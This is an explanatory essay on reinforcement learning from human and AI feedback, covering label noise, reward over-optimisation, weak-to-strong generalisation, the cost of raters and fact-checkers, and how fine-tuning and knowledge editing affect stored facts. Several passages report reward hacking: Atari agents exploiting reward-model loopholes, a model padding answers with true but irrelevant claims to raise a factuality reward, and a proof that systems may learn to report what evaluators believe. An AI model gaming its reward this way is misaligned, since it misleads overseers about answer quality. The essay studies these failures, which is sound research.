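Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs to play nine video games using preferences instead of the score. A rater compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. In most runs, the rater was software that used the game's real score to choose the better clip, so the team could add mistakes deliberately. People doing the same job mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. Random mistakes at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and give the reward model nothing to learn from. A few wrong labels among the informative pairs probably matter much more as a result.

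The human raters also misjudged some things consistently. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the program sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, although the game's score doesn't, and the program became passive. Adding raters with the same habits wouldn't have corrected this.

Random mistakes did more damage in an experiment with language models. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated raters with 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. A reward model trained on the labels then picked the best of n answers to each question. With no labels reversed, answers kept improving as n grew. With 25% reversed, quality rose and then fell. They saw no fall at the lower rates they tried, the highest of which was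 17.5%. Quality also didn't fall when they used the varied group of simulated raters without reversing any labels, so the random reversals were responsible for most of the fall.

Labels from real crowd workers produced a similar rise and fall. Each worker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, their error rate was about 26%, close to the rate at which the simulated labels caused trouble.

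This is consistent with the arithmetic, because random mistakes cancel out only when there are enough labels on similar answers. Dubois and colleagues had about 10,000 labelled pairs covering all sorts of requests, so the reward model learns some of the mistakes and overrates some answers. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand answers then tends to select an overrated one.

### Over-optimisation

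The rise and fall in AlpacaFarm is a case of over-optimisation, which can happen even when the labels contain no mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

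They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the average of log(p_new/p_start), the same quantity that the penalty in RLHF restrains. Its square root is d. The gain in true quality, R, followed one curve when the team picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for the best of n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

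In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is gone when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

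Noise in the reward model can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it eventually falls. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the score is then a real improvement, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the ones in the labelled pairs. For example, if longer answers were always better in those pairs, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra text has stopped being useful.

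The crowd workers in AlpacaFarm showed such a bias, preferring the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning on their labels more than doubled the average answer length in the best-performing runs. Dubois and colleagues still saw hallucinations in the longer answers and couldn't tell whether the models had become more factually accurate.

Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell steadily. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same labels four times brought none. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping the training earlier and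 didn't raise the quality achievable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh labels during training should also help. If the developer divides training into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on new labels at each stage, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Experiments on Atari games support the general idea. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model, the programs learned to exploit its loopholes in three games, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. When raters kept labelling the programs' latest behaviour, they could mark down each exploit as it appeared.

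New labels can close a loophole only if raters recognise it as one. If raters share a misconception, every new batch of labels will contain it. This problem couldn't arise in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. They acknowledge that a mismatch between raters' labels and what people actually want is a further source of over-optimisation, which their formulas don't capture.

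### How much more labels help

Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's judgements stand in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

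Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and prove that, under their assumptions, no method can beat it:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is d² (the distance the language model may move from its starting point), σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the labels can't support a larger gain than that. Moving the model further than the labels support risks over-optimisation.

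This limit rises slowly. When p is 1, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth. The team tested the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely. A curve proportional to log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

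When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the curve kept its shape and fitted slightly less well. Models can evidently keep improving in training even when a third of the labels are wrong. But this noise mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm, while the reversals in AlpacaFarm were just as frequent in obvious cases as in close ones. The proof also assumes that mistakes are random and that the answers' qualities are independent of each other. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human raters.

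### Can a model surpass its teachers?

A model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If 16% of the labels are wrong at random, the model can still be right far more than 84% of the time, because the errors follow no pattern it could learn. It might even avoid a mistake that its raters share, if it learned the correct answer from its pretraining text.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in the role of the raters. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out what it could do with good teaching. Their measure of success was

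gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much earlier model. The figure rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when their teachers were weakest, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability.

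They did worst at predicting which answers ChatGPT's raters preferred, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. Reward models perform this task, so the method was weakest on the step that RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than their raters, unless researchers find better techniques.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the difference in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to imitate its teacher more closely. With unlimited labels from its teacher, a student would eventually imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

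Human misconceptions may be harder to overcome than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make people's errors easy to imitate. Their student models' pretraining text also included examples of people performing the tested tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. The confidence term helps when the model has the right answer and the rater doesn't. But if the model has learned the rater's misconception from its training text, rewarding its confidence would make the misconception harder to remove.

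More recent work mostly clarifies when students can surpass their teachers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on a student's errors, and identifies the teacher's quality and overtraining on its labels as the main limits. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on hundreds of saved versions of language models. The ability to surpass a teacher appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. Without pretraining, the student couldn't overcome the teacher's bias. This fits the idea that the student's additional knowledge comes from its pretraining text rather than the labels.

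In *Trust Functions* (2026), a separate network uses the teacher's internal state to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. Training on the trusted labels closed nearly the whole gap. Developers can't read a human rater's internal state, but they could perhaps use the rater's track record or the time spent on each label. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preferences from outside the area they were trained on. Improvement within that area doesn't guarantee improvement elsewhere.

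### What labels alone can't settle

A model can overcome a mistake its raters share only if it has some evidence besides their labels. If raters believe a popular claim, they will approve answers that repeat it whether or not it is true. A model that relies on their labels alone will therefore behave the same way in either case, and will be wrong if the claim is false. Collecting more of these labels wouldn't help, because they too would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

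Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to put numbers on the damage from biased feedback. Raters are biased on a hidden share h of the questions, and a learner may ask for up to n labels. In the worst case, its expected loss is at least

(γ/4) · e^(−n·h·κ)

where γ measures how much is at stake on the affected questions and κ grows with the strength of the raters' leaning. Suppose the bias affects 5% of questions and raters there choose one answer 60% of the time. A thousand labels would then reduce the bound by 98%. This is therefore a limit on how fast a model can learn, and not an error floor. Gaikwad also calculates that a flag marking the affected questions would let the learner concentrate its labels on them and make the loss as small as it likes.

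However, the proof seems to contain a gap. It assumes that raters' labels differ between the two worlds it compares. But by the paper's definitions, raters lean towards the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other, and which answer is better also differs between the worlds. If there are only two answers, raters therefore favour the same one in both worlds, as in the example of the popular belief. The loss then never shrinks, however many labels the learner collects. Flagging the questions where raters are unreliable wouldn't remove the loss either, because a flag doesn't show what is true. It could still help by letting the model abstain on those questions.

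*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that meets the paper's definition of "robustly capable" learns to report what the evaluator would believe instead of what is true. This result doesn't apply to purely random mistakes, because they have no pattern to learn. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, some risk of the same outcome remains as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.

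Extra computing doesn't remove a consistent bias either. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents searched for solutions using guidance with a fixed error. Agents that searched for longer reached the error floor sooner, but the extra searching changed the floor by at most 0.49, when floors ranged up to 30.

Checks from outside the group of raters can lower the error floor because they add information that the raters' labels lack. In Chew and Williams (2026), *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, ordinary raters label a sample of items and an expert checks a random subset of it. Software learns to predict the expert's verdict from the raters' labels and other information, then uses the checked items to correct any remaining bias in the predictions. A majority vote among the raters would have kept their bias.

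Random selection matters because raters share misconceptions and so agree on some wrong answers. Many projects send an expert only the disputed items, so the expert would never see most of these mistakes. Chew and Williams allow the expert to check disputed items more often, but every item in the sample must have some chance of selection, including those all the raters agree on.

An expert can estimate the floor by checking a fairly small sample. If raters are wrong on 30% of items, an expert who checks 400 at random will usually estimate that rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. It is much harder to identify which of the unchecked items the raters got wrong. Chew and Williams' method corrects averages and other statistical estimates, but training a reward model requires a verdict on each answer. The method also treats the expert's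 verdicts as correct, so any misconception that experts share will remain.

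## What does human feedback cost, and can AI feedback replace it?

An expert can check a few hundred labels to estimate how often raters are wrong. Correcting the wrong labels takes far more checking, which adds to the cost.

### What developers pay

OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Their rankings contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but these provided less information than the same number of separate labels, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model began to memorise them after a single pass through the data.

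For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check facts in biographies written by language models. Pay now varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily summary of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers work in law, medicine and finance that is open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for this work ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. The 2026 figures are advertised rates, so they don't show what most people earn.

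Total spending is harder to establish, but one supplier's accounts indicate the scale. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report on a financial document from Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and judge training material. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from AI developers. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $410 million for the half-year. If their pay averaged $85 an hour, that would cover the full-time work of nearly 5,000 people. Some of this work is testing models rather than training them, but the industry as a whole spends more, because Scale AI, Surge AI and others sell similar services.

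### The price of a million rare facts

Suppose a developer wants three people to check each of a million claims about rare facts that each come up only once. Min and colleagues paid $4 to have each biography checked. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model, so each fact cost 10 to 15 cents to check. At that price, three million checks would cost between $290,000 and $460,000.

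This estimate is probably too low for rare facts. At $20 an hour, $4 pays for 12 minutes of work, or about 20 seconds per fact. The freelancers could work that fast because the subject of each biography had a Wikipedia page, so they could check the whole biography against one page. A one-off claim needs its own search. Raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study took a little over two minutes per sentence, and the postgraduates who checked citations for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim.

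| Who checks | Time per check | Hourly pay | Cost per check | Three checks on each of a million claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer with a Wikipedia page | 20 seconds | $15–25 | $0.10–0.15 | $0.3–0.5 million |
| Freelancer searching the web | 2 minutes | $20 | $0.67 | $2 million |
| Geophysicist | 5 minutes | $85 | $7.08 | $21 million |
| Lawyer at the top advertised rate | 5 minutes | $400 | $33 | $100 million |

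The geophysicist's pay is the midpoint of the $80 to $90 range in a December 2026 Mercor advertisement, listed on AITraining.jobs as *Geophysics Expert*. A developer who hired through a company with Mercor's margins would pay about 50% more than the table shows.

A leading developer could afford most of these sums. The main obstacle is that a million facts is a tiny share of what a model may be asked about. Checking the birthday of each of the world's roughly eight billion people three times, at ten cents a check, would cost $2.4 billion and cover only one fact per person. Most of those birthdays have no public record to check, and new facts appear every day.

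The labels also don't help with facts that nobody has checked. Once somebody has checked a fact, a preference label is a poor way to use it. A database that the model can search would supply the fact itself, and somebody could correct the entry later.

The money is better spent teaching the model a habit, such as abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, because that takes only a sample of facts. In the "hallucination tax" experiment, training on about 4,000 unanswerable mathematics problems was enough to make a small model refuse most unanswerable questions, including factual ones. Three specialist checks on each of 4,000 rare claims would cost about $85,000.

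The sample should include many obscure subjects, because models make more errors on them. Min and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The sample also needs facts that the model knows, or the model may learn to decline every question.

A reward model trained on some people's judgements of answers can predict other people's judgements almost as well. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Forty people can therefore supply a usable standard for answers, but they could never supply the facts, because learning the facts for one question helps much less with other questions.

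### Detecting careless raters

Higher pay doesn't guarantee careful work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that found more than 20% noise in preference labels. They ask how a company can tell which of its raters are paying attention.

In their simple model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The usual way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the two agree. This works badly for preferences, because careful people often disagree about which answer is better.

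Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A in every pair of answers. A careful rater and a careful expert would then agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A rater who flips a coin for a fifth of the items would agree with the expert 56.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 10,000 checks against the expert.

Many real pairs are clearer than that, but on three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford that many expert checks could have the expert do the labelling instead.

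Liu and colleagues recommend giving the rater some items twice, without an expert. The two labels match with probability

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater gives the same label 99% of the time and the one who coasts through a fifth of the work 89% of the time. About 60 repeated items are enough to tell them apart with the same 5% risk.

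This method is weak because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. It assumes that careless raters choose at random, but they can just as easily follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer without reading either. A rater who did this would pass, as would one who holds a firm misconception. For factual claims, a company can also include items whose answers it already knows, which would catch some of these raters.

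### Paying for careful work

Once a company has such a measure, it can base pay on it. A common scheme is a bonus for everyone who passes a threshold. The alternative is linear pay, in which each matching pair of labels adds a little. Liu and colleagues compared the two with an ideal in which the company could see exactly how careful each rater was. The company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks with the number of monitored items, n, in proportion to

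1/√(n log n) for a threshold bonus

1/n for linear pay

Increasing the number of monitored items from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 14 with a bonus and 100 with linear pay. They also proved that no other pay scheme can shrink the loss faster than 1/n.

The difference comes from luck, because a careful rater can still miss the threshold after a few mismatches and lose the whole bonus. People dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. With linear pay, the same mismatches cost the rater only a little. If raters didn't mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal however few items the company monitored.

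This is a mathematical result supported by simulations, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it on paid raters. It also shares the measure's weakness. Linear pay for consistent labels gives raters a reason to be consistent, and they can do that with much less work by following a fixed rule than by reading two long answers.

### How a model can replace the rater

In AI feedback, a model rather than a person judges the answers. This goes further than the AI critiques that help people rate answers, because no person sees the answers.

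For general quality, the developer writes principles, such as "prefer the answer that is honest about what it doesn't know". The developer then gives the judging model these principles, a question and two answers, and asks which answer fits the principles better. The model's choice becomes a preference label, and the rest of the training can proceed as in RLHF. Anthropic's version is called constitutional AI. The principles make the standard explicit and easy to change, but they contain no facts. A judge instructed to prefer the true answer will still approve a falsehood if it has learned the same misconception.

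Automatic fact-checkers, like the one that judged answers for HalluHard, try to get around this by splitting an answer into claims and searching for evidence on each. Even single sentences need splitting, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in Min and colleagues' data contained both supported and unsupported claims.

Models can split text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But a claim that accurately reflects the answer can still be too trivial to be worth checking or leave out an important qualification.

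Min and colleagues' best automated checkers estimated the overall share of supported claims to within 2 percentage points of the human figure. The researchers ran them on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. However, that accuracy is for averages, and a checker that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the average exactly right. Training requires a verdict on each answer, so these mistakes don't cancel. When ChatGPT was the checker, most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims.

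### How well fact-checkers find falsehoods

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers against human labels, including SAFE, which Google researchers published in 2024. SAFE made 94 searches and 125 calls to a language model for an average answer of 465 words. They tried it with only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, because it was so expensive to run.

Wang and colleagues scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a checker accepts supported sentences and how often it rejects unsupported ones. SAFE scored 53.5%, while a checker that accepted every sentence would score 50%. VeriScore, a later checker, reached 64.5% with the same small model as SAFE, and Wang and colleagues' own method reached 70.4% with a much larger one. SAFE might also do better with a stronger model.

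Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here. In a further test, a simple version of the checker, which looked up each sentence once, was right about 79% of the time. It accepted 95% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16% of the unsupported ones. Giving it twice as many search results lowered that rejection rate to 11%, perhaps because the additional text was mostly irrelevant. Searching again for the parts that the first search had left unresolved raised the rate to 52%.

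If a developer used the simple version as a reward, it would approve five in six unsupported sentences as if they were supported. The raters of passages in the experiment on misleading answers did better, approving about 65% to 70% of the wrong answers after training. The comparison is rough, because "unsupported" includes sentences for which the search merely found no evidence.

### Training against a fact-checker

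The best evidence on whether such a reward reduces falsehoods comes from Meta. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reason before writing long factual answers. They used VeriScore as the reward, and cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 powerful processors.

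Reinforcement learning needs feedback at that speed. The main training stage used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, or about 16,000 answers. At $4 an answer, human feedback would have cost about $64,000 for one run of a small model, and training would have had to wait for it.

The obvious reward is precision, the share of claims that the checker supports. A model can raise it by saying less, since a few safe claims are easier to get right than fifty detailed ones. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

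reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the checker supports. B is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and general quality.

Suppose one answer makes nine claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 45 are supported. On precision alone, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one 0.88. With λ at 0.01, they score almost the same, 0.923 and 0.921. With λ at 0.1, the long answer scores higher, 1.27 to 1.13, despite its five unsupported claims. The checker can count supported claims, but somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a fuller answer.

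Rewarding detail creates another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model gave an answer that was nearly all true, but hardly any of it was about him. It described him as an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and offered to say more about immigration law, which it then did at length.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answer was better than the original model's.

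| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

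The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. Adding the quality term lowered precision by a few points and made the answers slightly better than the original model's. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in these runs, so the loss of usefulness came from true but irrelevant statements. Answers did get shorter in the earlier stage, when the model learned by copying its own most precise answers. Precision rose by 11 points in that stage, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter.

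The training halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones, but nearly a third of the claims still had no support. Both the reward and the final measurement came from VeriScore, though it used different models for each, so part of the gain may come from learning what VeriScore tends to accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they didn't have people verify the results because it would have cost too much, at about $4 an answer.

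*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also protects quality by adding other rewards to a factual one, including a penalty for excessive length and a score from an ordinary reward model. That score keeps answers readable, but it can bring back the biases of the raters the fact-checker was meant to replace.

### What model judges miss

A fact-checker gets evidence from outside the model, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge is likely to overlook the mistakes that a similar model makes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by comparing answers that a model had revised using a user's feedback with answers it had revised without that feedback.

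The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a database command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini also wrote the feedback a user might give. Two models then revised each faulty answer. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real user feedback from chatbot conversations.

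| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

In the trials with inserted errors, the feedback explained how to fix the problem. Vaguer feedback helped less, but even a bare statement that something was wrong raised Gemini's rate by about 3 points and Qwen's by about 10.

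Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the two revisions of each answer. In three of the four settings, it chose the revision written without feedback more often than the one written with it. That could be reasonable when both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where just the revision with feedback had fixed it. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge picked the corrected version in 55% of the cases with inserted errors and 34% of those with real feedback. In the rest, it chose the faulty version or called a tie. For Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected version in 81% and 54% of cases, respectively.

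When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected version 88% of the time for problems a model could have fixed without help, and 72% of the time for problems where the model needed feedback. This difference would be expected if models share blind spots with the models they judge.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the judge could evidently recognise most of the inserted errors when nothing else differed. It preferred the original answer to the same answer with the error added at least 97% of the time. Revisions written without feedback changed style more and content less, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished style. Raters are similarly swayed by confident writing.

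The figures for real conversations are less certain than the others. A model judged whether each revision had solved the user's problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. About half of the users' comments expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, and the researchers removed these because they shouldn't change the answer for everybody. The researchers only revised individual answers, so the study doesn't show that training on such feedback would make a model more accurate.

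Still, written corrections cost the developer almost nothing to collect, and they can contain information that a thumbs-up lacks, such as what the faulty command did when the user ran it. Sorting millions of them by hand would be expensive, so a developer would probably use a model to select the ones that improve the answer. The experiment suggests that this filter would often discard corrections that the model couldn't have made by itself.

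## Does correction carry over to falsehoods and harmful content that nobody corrected?

Discarding some useful corrections would matter less if each remaining one improved many other answers. Developers depend on this because raters see so few of the answers a model can give. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. A chatbot that gets 100 million questions a day receives that many every half minute, and few of them match a rated prompt. Whether feedback can remove falsehoods therefore depends on how training on one answer changes the others.

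Correcting one falsehood may change too few of a model's other answers, or the wrong ones. A model that learns somebody's correct birthday might still get their age wrong, and might start to get other people's birthdays wrong.

### Teaching new facts can damage old ones

Schulman had predicted that a model would learn to bluff from example answers containing facts it lacked. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how such examples affect facts the model already has. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, always with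 true answers.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with the known ones. Performance on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. If the team stopped training then, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on other questions. The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. In that case, accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known fell from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% at the end.

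A simple equation described most of the variation in test accuracy, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. On kinds of question that weren't in the training set, the effects had the same signs but were less than half as large. Learning where one place is could therefore make the model more likely to be wrong about who founded an unrelated organisation.

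Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". In a training set that was half unknown facts, this cut wrong answers from 57 to 22 per 100 test questions, but also cut right answers by about 7. Training for longer stopped making the answers less accurate. So the unknown facts were more useful for teaching the model to abstain than for teaching it the facts.

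The experiment used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in three small open models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other previously known facts. The table shows results for the smallest model.

| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
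|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

Attention layers pass information between words, while other layers seem to store most of the facts. Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions without teaching it new facts, which is enough if a developer wants to change only the style of the answers. Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts but penalises it for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself, much like the penalty in RLHF. Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2. On ordinary instruction data, where facts are incidental, the loss was 7.4 points with standard training and 1.7 with self-distillation.

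Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause by teaching the models invented facts. When they taught a model that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A lack of storage space therefore can't explain the damage. More likely, similar names have overlapping representations inside the model, so changing one disturbs the others.

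Kaplan and colleagues see this as evidence against a general habit of bluffing, since the model should develop that habit whatever the new names look like. This isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to bluff only about codes. They also counted errors only on questions the model had previously answered correctly, whereas Schulman was mainly worried about questions it couldn't answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study of that problem by Kang and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training examples. Both mechanisms could easily operate at once.

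*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model that had learned a new fact became much more likely to produce the answer's words, even in unrelated contexts.

### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this damage by changing only the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. For example, a developer might change a model's answer about Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami without further training on text.

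But changing one fact can change others. If Messi plays for Inter Miami, he presumably no longer lives in France, while his nationality stays the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether thousands of edits carried over correctly to related facts. They counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only related questions whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit. Average accuracy on the related questions was only 38% to 66%. With one widely used method, the model kept giving its old answer in about a quarter of the failures. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or none at all.

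Those were old models, and editing methods have improved since, but a more recent test isn't much more encouraging. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to GPT-J, an open model from 2021. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same also changed. These unwanted changes were more common where the model represented many facts close together, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' explanation. Huang and colleagues' own method, which computes the related changes together and rejects edits that look risky, did better on both measures.

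Cohen and colleagues got better results by stating the new fact in the prompt. On LLaMA, this beat the editing method by 29 percentage points on average. This is close to what a search tool does. It does not change the model's weights, but the correction lasts only as long as the fact is in the prompt.

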